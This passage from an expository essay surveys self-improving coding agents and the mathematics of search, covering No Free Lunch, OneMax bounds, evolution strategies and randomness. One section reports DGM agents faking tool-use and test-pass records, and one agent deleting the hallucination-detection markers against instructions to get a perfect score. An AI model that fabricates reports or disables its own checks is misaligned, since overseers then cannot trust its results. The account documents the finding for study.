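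The researchers used two sets of programming tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix problems that people reported in real Python projects, and hidden tests determine whether each fix works. Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The underlying language models did not change during a run.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On a subset of 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The gain on the full Polyglot set was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, which suggests that the subset gave too high an estimate of the improvement.

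Many of the useful changes were ordinary software engineering. The first agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, and a descendant acquired a tool for replacing specific text. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded that lineage.

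Three ablations show how much the system's main features contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement: the first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. One bad change was enough to weaken every later agent, because there was no earlier version to return to. Without self-improvement, SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the gain didn't require agents to become better editors. Self-improvement did make edits more reliable, since 51% of child agents could still edit code with it, compared with 32.5% without it.

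These comparisons hold the number of iterations constant, but not the cost. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. The comparisons don't show what the cheaper versions would have achieved with twice the budget. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and found consistent scores, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

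Another experiment tested whether the improvements depended on the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8% on that benchmark with the same model, only slightly above the first agent's 35.6%. Some changes therefore helped with several models, while others mainly compensated for one model's weaknesses.

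### An agent that disabled its own check

The DGM's agents sometimes claimed to have used tools when they hadn't. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes an agent that wrote a false record of running tests and passing them. The record became part of the agent's context, so the agent went on as if its code had passed.

Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for a solution. They modified the software to place special markers in the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the language model wrote the markers itself, it was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score from 0 to 2, with higher scores for making no false claims and for actually using tools.

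In a run of 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 with legitimate changes, such as removing false tool output from its text. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, by removing the code that produced the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector found nothing, but the agent could still make false claims.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents during self-modification, and found this kind of gaming more frequent when they didn't. In this case, hiding the code wasn't enough, because the evaluator relied on markers that the agents could edit. A similar weakness had let EURISKO's heuristic receive credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Sakana AI says the archive made the problem easy to detect, because it recorded every change. But someone still had to examine the changes, because the perfect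 score didn't reveal the problem.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The DGM judges a parent mainly by its own performance, but an agent that solves many tasks may be bad at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judge it by how well its descendants perform. They borrow the term "clade" from biology for an agent together with all its descendants, and estimate the agent's potential as

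(tasks passed by the clade)/(tasks attempted by the clade)

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks, but its two children pass 12 each. Pooling the three results gives A an estimate of 54/180, or 30%. Agent B passes 24 of 60 and its children pass 33 and 36, so its estimate is 93/180, or 52%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) would usually build on B, although A itself passes more tasks.

The HGM chooses agents by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its estimate and picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider for agents with fewer test results, so the HGM sometimes picks them over agents with higher estimates. This is useful because an agent with few results may be better than its estimate suggests. The distributions become narrower as the budget runs out.

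The HGM also runs one task at a time and can stop testing an unpromising agent, whereas the DGM gives each new agent a batch of tasks immediately. The HGM creates a new agent when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 55 agents after 800 tests, compared with only 13 if every agent had to attempt 60 tasks.

Wang and colleagues checked their estimate by measuring its correlation with the best score that an agent's descendants reached. They left out the results most directly connected with that score so that the estimate would not already include it. On SWE-bench, the correlation weighted by the number of tests behind each estimate was 0.78 for the HGM's measure and 0.29 for the DGM's. The unweighted correlations were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41.

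The researchers then compared three systems, giving each the same starting agent and up to 800 tests. One was SICA, an earlier self-improving agent that builds on its best version so far.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
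| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM's agents solved 34 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's solved 32, which is weak evidence that the HGM's agents are better. The difference in processor time is much larger, but some of that saving comes from running tests and modifications in parallel, without making them wait for each other, rather than from the rule for choosing parents.

In a longer run that used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related set that the search had not used, the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading agent designed by people. All three agents used the same language model.

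In both the DGM and the HGM, an agent learns mainly from its own line of descent. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Group-Evolving Agents*. Their system selects two parents at a time, using both performance and novelty, and gives each the other's code changes, failed attempts and test results. Software can freely copy gains between lineages, which biological lineages can rarely do once they have split.

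This system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while a version modelled on the DGM reached 56.7% with about the same number of agents and the same sequence of language models. Both runs switched to a stronger language model for the last third of their iterations, which probably explains part of the rise from the initial 20%, but not the gap between the two systems.

### Making the editing procedure editable

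The DGM can become better at editing itself because its tasks also involve editing code. An agent that improved at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at modifying its own program. The DGM's fixed routine for proposing improvements is also designed specifically for coding agents.

Hyperagents, a later system, can rewrite its own editing procedure. This gave it no clear advantage over the original DGM on Polyglot, where Zhang and colleagues report that its score on the full set rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same gain as the DGM's. They expected larger differences on tasks unrelated to editing code.

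One such task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write a reward function, which scores a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and the final test required them to write rewards that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs, where higher is better.

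| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by people for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editing procedure | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did significantly better than the original DGM and both ablations. Its lead over the DGM with rewritten instructions was not statistically significant. An editable procedure could therefore replace work that people had done by hand, but the experiment doesn't show that it did the work better.

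The starting agent's scores of zero for paper decisions make the improvement look larger than it was. The agent failed because its answers were not in the required format, although its language model may have been able to judge the papers. Part of the gain came from learning to submit answers in that format. Later versions also developed checklists and explicit rules for decisions.

The editing procedure changed as well. Some versions began to record the score of every generation and to store notes on what had worked, so that information about earlier edits was available for later ones. One note included the observation that a recent change had made the agent accept almost every paper, along with a plan to correct this.

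To test whether such changes were useful elsewhere, the researchers moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They kept the editing procedure fixed and gave it 50 attempts to improve the grading agent. The original procedure achieved a median gain of zero, compared with 0.630 for evolved agents transferred whole. Most of the benefit came from the evolved editing procedure, which gave a gain of 0.620 when transferred alone, compared with 0.100 for the part that performed the task.

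This advantage shrank when the original agent had enough time to improve its own editing procedure. After 200 iterations in which both parts could change, the median score on mathematics grading was 0.640 for runs that began with transferred agents and 0.610 for runs that began with the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred procedure helped early in the search but did not clearly raise the final scores.

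## How many trials knowledge saves

Knowledge of a problem lets a search reach a good candidate in fewer trials. The number saved depends on how well the knowledge fits the problem, and mathematicians have calculated it for a few simple cases.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. Their theorem concerns a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores. A problem is a function f that gives each candidate a score, and a method can learn about f only by trying candidates. Let a and b be any two methods that never try the same candidate twice. For any number of trials m, and any measure of performance that depends only on the scores seen so far,

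Σ performance(a, f, m) = Σ performance(b, f, m)

Each sum runs over all possible functions f and gives them equal weight. With 1,000 candidates and ten possible scores, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such functions, and in almost all of them the scores form no useful pattern.

Suppose the shop's sorting program can switch to merge sort at a list length of 8, 16 or 24, and each setting is either fast or slow. That makes eight possible problems. A program that tries 8 and then 16 finds a fast setting in six of them, as does one that tries 8 and then 24. Letting the result for 8 decide what to try next doesn't help, because if 8 is slow, four problems remain, and 16 and 24 are each fast in two of them. When all eight problems have equal weight, the scores a method has seen carry no information about the scores it hasn't.

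The theorem also covers methods that choose at random or seem absurd. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of a search for low scores. On average over all functions, a method that moves towards lower scores does no better than one that moves towards higher ones.

Knowledge changes the result by making some problems more likely than others. If the settings 8 and 16 always have the same speed, only four problems are possible. Trying 8 and then 24 finds a fast setting in three of them, while trying 8 and then 16 does so in two. If 8 and 24 always have the same speed instead, the two counts swap.

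In general, if P(f) is the probability that f is the problem at hand, then

expected performance of a = Σ P(f) × performance(a, f, m)

A method does well if it performs best on the functions it is most likely to face, so any advantage over blind search comes from matching the method to the problem. Wolpert and Macready suggest that years of research on the travelling-salesman problem have produced such a match. The resulting methods suit the kinds of route that researchers care about, although nobody has written down how probable each kind is.

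The theorem does not imply that all methods are equal on real problems. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. When the problems in a class are equally likely, all methods have the same average performance if and only if the class is closed under permutation. A class is closed under permutation if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the class. The class in which 8 and 16 have the same speed isn't closed, because it contains the problem in which only 24 is fast but not the one in which only 16 is.

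Even in a closed class, methods have to match only on average. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) compared all 24 possible evaluation orders on a small closed class and found that their mean efficiency was identical. One method may still beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose narrowly on many.

Closed classes are rare. With three settings and two speeds, 15 of the 255 possible classes are closed. With ten settings, only 2,047 of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ are closed. Igel and Toussaint also show that realistic restrictions on a class usually keep it from being closed. For example, a class isn't closed if no two neighbouring candidates differ by the full range of scores. The shop's program meets this condition if moving the switching point from 16 to 17 never turns the fastest routine into the slowest.

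Some method must therefore have an advantage on most realistic classes, but we can't tell from this which one. Wolpert and Macready stress that a problem's structure justifies a method only if someone knows the structure and builds it into the method. In the example with three settings, a designer who knew only that two had the same speed would have no reason to prefer either order.

Wolpert applies the same reasoning to choosing the learning method that is most accurate on data held back from training, as researchers often do. Averaged over all possible functions, choosing the least accurate method would work just as well on new data. A self-modifying system that keeps the version that scored best in tests therefore relies on the assumption that test results are a guide to later tasks. Hardly anyone disputes this assumption, but it is knowledge about the world.

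### A hidden string of 100 bits

A standard test problem called OneMax shows how many trials different kinds of knowledge save. The task is to find a hidden string of n bits, and a guess's score is the number of bits it gets right. The string is usually all ones, but for a method that doesn't know this, the task is the same whatever the string is. The problem resembles Dawkins's weasel program, with two symbols instead of 27.

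Suppose first that n is 100 and the evaluator reports only whether the whole string is right. Igel and Toussaint's formula for the average number of trials when scores offer no guidance is (|X| + 1)/(k + 1), where |X| is the number of candidates and k is the number of acceptable ones. Here |X| is 2¹⁰⁰ and k is 1, so the search takes about 6 × 10²⁹ trials on average.

With the real OneMax score, mutation and selection are enough. A simple evolutionary algorithm keeps one parent and flips each of its bits with probability 1/n. The child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. If w bits are wrong, the chance of correcting exactly one of them and changing nothing else is

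w × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ w/(en)

where e is about 2.718. The average wait for such a mutation is en/w trials. Adding up these waits for w = n, n − 1, …, 1 gives approximately

e × n × ln n

For 100 bits, this is about 1,250 trials. The true average is somewhat lower, because a random string starts with about half its bits right and one mutation sometimes corrects two. The final ten corrections take most of the time, about 800 trials, because nearly every mutation then hits a bit that is already right.

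A program written with the knowledge that each bit adds to the score separately can avoid this waste. It scores one string, then flips each bit in turn and keeps the flip if the score rises, which takes 101 trials in total.

It can save more trials by flipping two bits at once and interpreting the change in score. If the score rises by 2, both bits were wrong, and if it falls by 2, both were right. If the score stays the same, exactly one was wrong, and flipping one of them back shows which. This takes 1.5 trials per pair on average, or about 76 trials for the whole string.

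Information theory sets a lower limit on the number of trials. A score has 101 possible values, so t scores can distinguish at most 101ᵗ strings. To distinguish all 2¹⁰⁰ strings, t must be at least 100/log₂ 101, which is about 15. One method scores a set of random strings and then works out which hidden string is consistent with all the results. It comes within a factor of about two of the limit. It needs more trials than the limit partly because most random strings score close to 50, so each score carries only about 4.4 bits instead of the maximum of 6.7.

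| Method | What it relies on | Trials for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing with an all-or-nothing score | Nothing | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| Mutation and selection | Better strings score higher | About 1,250 |
| Flipping one bit at a time | Each bit counts separately | 101 |
| Random strings and deduction | The score is the exact number of correct bits | About 30 |
| Lower limit for any method that starts without knowing the string | – | About 15 |

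The figures of 30 and 15 come from leading terms in formulas for large n, so they are approximate for 100 bits.

### Why mutation needs more trials

The theory behind these numbers classifies methods by how they may produce new candidates. *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018) describes the class that best represents search by mutation. Its methods may draw a string uniformly at random or mutate one earlier string without bias, treating all positions and both bit values alike. Per Kristian Lehre and Carsten Witt proved that, for large n, every such method needs at least a constant multiple of n log n trials on OneMax. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) notes that the simple evolutionary algorithm achieves this order, as does a local search that flips one random bit at a time. The systematic sweep isn't in this class because it flips positions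 in a fixed sequence and so treats them differently.

Without these restrictions, the smallest possible number of trials is of order n/log n. *Faster Black-Box Algorithms Through Higher Arity Operators* (2010) gives a lower bound of n/log n and an upper bound of about 2n/log n, with logarithms to base 2. According to *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012), Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi had found these orders of growth decades earlier. Researchers in evolutionary computation overlooked their work for several years and proved the bounds again.

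A small memory doesn't explain the gap, because methods that store only one earlier string can still solve OneMax in on the order of n/log n trials. So can methods that use only the ranking of strings, not their scores. But combining several parents does help an unbiased method. With k parents, where k is between 2 and log n, it can finish in on the order of n/k trials. The search can use two strings to record which positions it has already tested, by making them agree on those positions and differ on the rest.

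These savings disappear if the knowledge is wrong. Suppose the 100 bits form 50 pairs, and a pair scores 2 if both bits are right, 1 if both are wrong and 0 if only one is right. A sweep that flips one bit at a time gets stuck with both bits wrong in about half the pairs, because correcting only one bit lowers the score. The evolutionary algorithm can escape by flipping both bits of a pair together, but the chance of this for a particular pair is about 1 in 27,000 per trial. Correcting 25 pairs this way takes about 100,000 trials. A program given the pairings can test every combination in each pair and finish within 151 trials.

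Doerr (2018) points out in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* that such counts leave out the time a method spends deciding what to try. Some problems that probably have no fast algorithm can therefore be solved in a modest number of trials. For OneMax, a program that checked all 2¹⁰⁰ strings against the 30 scores would need about 40 trillion years at a billion strings per second. The minimum number of trials can also depend on whether a method may make random choices, as it does for a related problem called LeadingOnes.

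### Chaitin's mutating programs

*To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) compares blind and directed search on a much harder problem, naming the largest whole number that a program of at most N bits can produce. A search keeps one program and replaces it whenever a mutation results in one that names a larger number.

Exhaustive search takes time of order 2^N. Whatever the current program is, some mutation replaces it with the best N-bit program in one step, but the probability of that mutation is only about 1/2^N, so each extra bit doubles the expected wait.

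The faster searches use a number called Ω, the probability that a program whose bits come from coin tosses eventually halts, or stops running. Chaitin considers programs that contain an estimate of Ω. Each one lists other programs that halt, adds up their probabilities until the total reaches its estimate, and then outputs how many programs it has counted. A higher estimate makes the count larger, as long as it stays below Ω. If the estimate is above Ω, the total never reaches it and the program runs forever.

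Chaitin's mutation number k raises the estimate by 1/2ᵏ. Suppose that Ω is about 0.7 and the estimate starts at zero:

1. Adding 1/2 gives 0.5, which is below Ω, so the search keeps the change.
2. Adding 1/4 gives 0.75, so the program never halts and the search rejects the change.
3. Adding 1/8 gives 0.625, and the search keeps the change.
4. Adding 1/16 gives 0.6875, and the search keeps this change too.

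Each trial determines one more binary digit of Ω. A program with the first N digits right outputs a number close, in Chaitin's sense, to the largest that any N-bit program can output. Reaching such a number by choosing the mutations by hand and applying them in order therefore takes a number of trials proportional to N. Chaitin calls this "intelligent design", with himself as the designer.

In the remaining case, the mutations are randomly chosen programs. A mutation that takes n bits to write has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Mutation number k takes about log₂ k bits to write, because its program mainly has to specify k. Its probability is therefore roughly 1/k, so the expected wait for it is roughly k trials. Waiting for mutations 1 to N in order takes about 1 + 2 + … + N trials, which is of order N². Chaitin's full bound is slightly higher, N²(log N)^(1+ε) for any small positive ε. Other mutations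 may happen in between, but they do no harm because the search accepts only improvements.

For N = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, exhaustive search takes about 10³⁰ trials, random programs take 10,000, and mutations chosen by hand take 100. In earlier work, Chaitin used random changes to individual bits and could prove only the exponential result. When mutations were programs, random search could build on its successes, so the distribution of mutations mattered greatly. He has not proved that random programs must be slower than mutations chosen by hand.

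The model relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer in general. The search needs it to tell whether a mutated program will halt and to discard mutations that would themselves run forever. The trial counts therefore describe an idealised search that nobody could run. Chaitin accepts the oracle as a judge of programs but calls its use on mutations questionable. In *An Algorithmic God*, Chaitin (2015) also concedes that these mutations are very different from the small changes that occur in DNA.

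Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* illustrates the idea with a monkey at a keyboard. The monkey has almost no chance of typing the first 15,000 digits of pi. A C program that prints them can be as short as 133 characters, so the monkey is far more likely to type the program, although it would still need about 10²⁶³ attempts on a 95-key keyboard.

Hernández-Orozco, Zenil and Kiani (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, tested a version that a computer can run. The search tried to match a target grid of zeros and ones, and its score was the number of cells that differed. It favoured mutations that produced grids with short descriptions, using an approximate measure of description length. When the target had a regular structure, this took fewer trials than choosing all mutations with equal probability. The researchers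 expected the advantage to shrink as targets became less regular, as it would if it depended on how well the method matched the problem.

Even a simple change to the distribution of mutations had a large effect. When all mutations were equally likely and targets were random, the search took an average of 215 trials if a mutation could change one cell and 1,867 if it could change up to two. Lee Spector, who works on genetic programming, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted the bias towards simplicity would help beyond the problem in the study.

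### Searching billions of parameters

A neural network's parameters are effectively continuous, so a search can look for small changes that would raise the score. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that, apart from a few extreme cases, no theorem like Wolpert and Macready's holds for functions of real numbers. Such problems can still be hard, and blind search seems especially unsuited to large networks because it could move in so many directions.

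Evolution strategies are a family of methods that estimate a direction from random trials. The search makes N copies of the current parameters θ and adds random noise to each. Copy i has parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ contains one random number for each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. If R is the score, the estimated gradient is

g = (1/(Nσ)) × [R(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + R(θ + σε_N)ε_N]

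The search then replaces θ with θ + αg, where α is the step size. Changes that scored well move the parameters in their direction more than changes that scored badly.

Suppose θ is a single number, 16, and σ is 4. Two trials with ε = 1 and ε = −1 test the values 20 and 12, which score 7 and 5. The estimate is (7 − 5)/(2 × 4) = 0.25, the slope between the two points.

Each trial returns only one number, however many parameters it changes, and that number measures the combined effect of all the changes. Suppose the score has a constant slope in every direction and the search subtracts the current score from each result. With d parameters and N trials, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is then (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient. With 10 parameters and 30 trials, this factor is 0.37. With a billion parameters and the same 30 trials, it is about 33 million,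 so the estimate is almost entirely noise. The search would need about a billion trials to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. It could spread these trials over small updates, but at 30 trials each it would need more than 30 million updates.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Anirudh Vemula and others of how much exploration different search methods need. When a method varies a model's parameters, the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters. Reinforcement learning usually varies the model's outputs instead, and in the same analysis the exploration it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of steps before the reward. Most researchers still expected evolution strategies, which vary parameters, to fail on language models. Earlier versions had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few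 million parameters.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using a population of 30 copies. The task, Countdown, is to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so the copies' outputs differed only because their parameters did. The software saved a great deal of memory by storing the random seed behind each change instead of the change itself.

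Evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 32.5% for the best of three reinforcement-learning setups. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they raised it from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3%. They did best on all seven models, using the same settings for each, although the smallest model reached only 14.4%. These results come from one task, whose answers a program can check exactly.

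*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) later applied the method to training models to judge their own knowledge. The score depends on how a model's answer relates to its separate statement about that answer, which makes standard gradient-based training difficult. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) examines how many different problems models trained with evolution strategies can solve given several attempts.

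The small populations may be enough because fine-tuning depends on far fewer directions than a model has parameters. Suppose a score depends on only 20 combinations of a billion parameters. Random changes in every other direction don't affect the score, so the search behaves as if there were 20 parameters. With 30 trials, the error factor falls from 33 million to 0.7. In a real model, changes in the other directions would do some harm, but it could be much less than the parameter count suggests.

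Another explanation is that the models had already learned most of what they needed. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) supports this by comparing fine-tuning with pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of data. Earlier fine-tuning studies tried about 100 or fewer different changes per update, but pretraining in this paper's experiments needed many more. The changes in fine-tuning are still random, but earlier training may have made useful ones easier to find. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two kinds of training also have different tasks and scores.

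Qiu and colleagues also point to how reinforcement learning assigns credit. If a long answer receives only one score, it is hard to tell which of its tokens deserved it. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by scoring a whole set of parameters. This could explain an advantage over reinforcement learning, but it doesn't explain how 30 trials can be enough to search billions of parameters.

### When testing is cheaper than thinking

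Comparing methods by number of trials favours those that do a lot of computation before each trial. Wolpert and Macready's theorem leaves out computing time, and so do the OneMax bounds. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues assumed that calculating the probabilities of mutations took no time, although in practice it was the slowest step.

Suppose deducing the hidden 100-bit string takes one minute of calculation and 30 trials, while mutation takes 1,250 trials and almost no calculation. If a trial takes a millisecond, mutation finishes in 1.25 seconds and deduction in about 60 seconds. If a trial takes a minute, mutation takes almost 21 hours and deduction 31 minutes. The two methods are equally fast when a trial takes about 49 milliseconds.

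Tyler's concession that thinking uses computation also applies to a system that pays for each proposal separately. If a proposal costs c to make and t to test, and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

(c + t)/p

Suppose a language model's edits to the sorting program cost 1 cent each, and one in five is good. Random edits cost almost nothing to make, but only one in 10,000 is good. Processor time for testing costs 5 cents an hour.

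| Length of each test | Cost of a good random edit | Cost of a good edit from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | $0.0007 | $0.05 |
| 0.36 seconds | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| 1 minute | $8.33 | $0.054 |

Blind trials are more efficient than informed proposals when a test takes less than about a third of a second. Tests of self-modifying agents take much longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $275 per iteration, so testing 10,000 random edits at that price would cost $2.75 million. The actual cost would be lower because most random edits would break the agent immediately and fail a cheap preliminary check, but informed proposals would still have a large advantage.

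A trial can also do damage. A faulty sorting routine does little harm if it fails on stored lists, but it could lose the shop a day's sales if the program tried it on live orders. The risk of damage makes careful reasoning worthwhile even when the test is quick.

Reasoning can also save more time than it takes if several searches use the result. If an hour of analysis produces a better rule for proposing edits, and the rule saves 50 seconds per search, the program recovers the hour after 72 searches.

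## Whether search needs randomness

Campbell's claim was that innovation needs blind variation. The claim that search needs a random draw is narrower and easier to test.

Evolutionary programs usually rely on a pseudorandom generator, whose formula starts from a number called the seed, so their draws are rarely truly random. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 1, it produces 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on, going through all 16 possible values before repeating. Practical generators have much longer cycles.

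If the seed, the code and the order of operations stay the same, an evolutionary search makes the same mutations every time and reaches the same result. This is why Qiu and colleagues could record each change to a language model by storing only its seed. Search therefore doesn't strictly need randomness, since deterministic programs already run evolutionary searches. It may still work better when its choices have no pattern.

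### Searching in a fixed order

The Gödel machine's initial search for proofs is a version of Levin search, or universal search, which makes no random choices. Leonid Levin described this search in 1973 for any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of l bits 1/2ˡ of the time. These fractions add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. If a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search takes at most about t × 2ˡ steps.

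Suppose a 10-bit program needs a million steps to solve a problem and a 30-bit program needs only 100. The search would take about a billion total steps to finish the first and about 107 billion to finish the second, so the shorter program would solve the problem first despite being slower. Hutter describes universal search as the fastest method, apart from a large constant factor (here 2ˡ for a program of l bits), for inverting functions, which means finding an input that gives a required output.

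Randomly choosing which program to run at each step, with the same probabilities, wouldn't make this search faster. It would still take t × 2ˡ steps on average to give a program its t turns.

In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, one candidate is right and the scores of the others don't help locate it. With 20 bits there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates. A search that draws candidates at random, and may draw the same one twice, needs 1,048,576 trials on average. After that many trials, it has a 37% chance of not having found the needle. A search that counts upwards from 00…0 needs about 524,289 trials on average and never more than 1,048,576.

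The saving comes from avoiding repeats, so shuffling all the candidates and working through them would give the same average. A generator like the toy one above can do this with almost no memory, since it visits every value once in a scrambled order.

The average for counting assumes that the needle is equally likely to be anywhere. If it is always near the end, counting takes about a million trials. Searching in a freshly shuffled random order takes about 524,289 trials on average, wherever the needle is.

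### "Worse Than Random"

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Worse Than Random* that randomness can improve an algorithm only if some step of the original did worse than random. Anyone who knows enough to recognise that step should be able to use the same knowledge to write a deterministic algorithm that beats the randomised one.

His main example is a lock with 160,000 combinations and a program that keeps entering 0-0-0-0. Entering random combinations would be better, but only because the correct combination stays the same, which makes repeating a failed attempt useless. If the lock changed its combination every second, 0-0-0-0 would be as good a guess as any. Someone who knows that the combination is fixed can try each combination once, which halves the average number of attempts from 160,000 to about 80,000.

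A fixed order can also be worse than random. Yudkowsky describes a dial lock that accepts any number within two places of the right one. Suppose the combination has three numbers, each from 0 to 49 on a circular dial. A random attempt then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, so random guessing takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Counting up one place at a time takes about 53,000, because neighbouring attempts test nearly the same combinations. Counting in steps of five avoids this overlap, so it covers every combination within 1,000 attempts and takes about 500 on average. Someone who understands why random guessing beats the first fixed order can use that knowledge to find the second, which is better than both.

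Yudkowsky applies the argument to evolutionary algorithms and other local searches, which look for better candidates close to good ones. Most of their power comes from the knowledge that good candidates tend to have good neighbours. A programmer improves such a search by changing the formula that sets each neighbour's probability, not by finding a purer source of random numbers.

He also discusses noise in training. Suppose a neural network sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones and learns to predict blue with 90% probability, because it adjusts itself too strongly after each card. Mixing in random cards, half of each colour, could bring the prediction back to 70%. Smaller adjustments would do the same without corrupting the data. If the original cards came in a repeating sequence of seven blue and three red, the random cards could hide that pattern.

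In a follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky says that when he reads that randomisation improves an algorithm, he checks the mathematics for a fault in the original or a hidden disadvantage in the randomised version.

### Opponents and costs

Yudkowsky allows two exceptions to his principle. Randomness can protect a method from an intelligent opponent, and using all the available knowledge may take more effort than it saves. *The Power of Noise*, an essay on his debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, mostly sides with Aaronson, who holds that randomness can help. It also argues that their disagreement is about more than the meaning of words.

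An opponent who can predict what a method will do can choose the problem it handles worst. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by picking one item, separating the smaller items from the larger ones, and sorting each part in the same way. If it always picks the first item, a list of 1,000 orders already in sequence takes 499,500 comparisons. A shop whose orders arrive almost in sequence could have this problem without any opponent. If quicksort picks items at random, it takes about 11,000 comparisons on average for any list of 1,000 different items, and nobody can prepare a bad list in advance.

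This example doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because merge sort is deterministic and never needs more than 8,977 comparisons for such a list. But someone had to invent merge sort, while making quicksort pick its pivots at random takes one line of code.

When a search is stuck at a local optimum, careful analysis might find a better starting point, but restarting somewhere random may take less effort, just as running quick tests can take less effort than thinking.

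### Yao's principle

In 1977, the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved a theorem that makes the disagreement precise. A randomised method amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones, since fixing all its random draws in advance leaves a deterministic method. Let R be a randomised method, A a deterministic one, x a problem, and D a probability distribution over problems. If there are finitely many problems and deterministic methods,

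min over R of (max over x of the expected cost of R on x) = max over D of (min over A of the average cost of A on problems drawn from D)

The left side is the amount of computation the best randomised method uses on its worst problem. The right side is the average amount the best deterministic method uses when the problems come from the hardest distribution and the method's designer knows that distribution.

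Suppose exactly one of the switching points 8, 16 and 24 makes the shop's program fast. Trying them in any fixed order takes three trials in the worst case. Trying them in a random order takes two on average, whichever switching point is fast. If each switching point is equally likely to be the fast one, every fixed order also takes two on average, so both sides of the equation equal 2.

The theorem supports Yudkowsky when someone knows how likely each problem is. A randomised method's average performance is then a weighted average of the performance of deterministic methods, so at least one of those must do at least as well. The theorem supports his critics when nobody knows the probabilities, or when a method has to perform well on every problem. It also doesn't show how to find the good deterministic method, and finding it may take a lot of work.

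### A proven advantage for random methods

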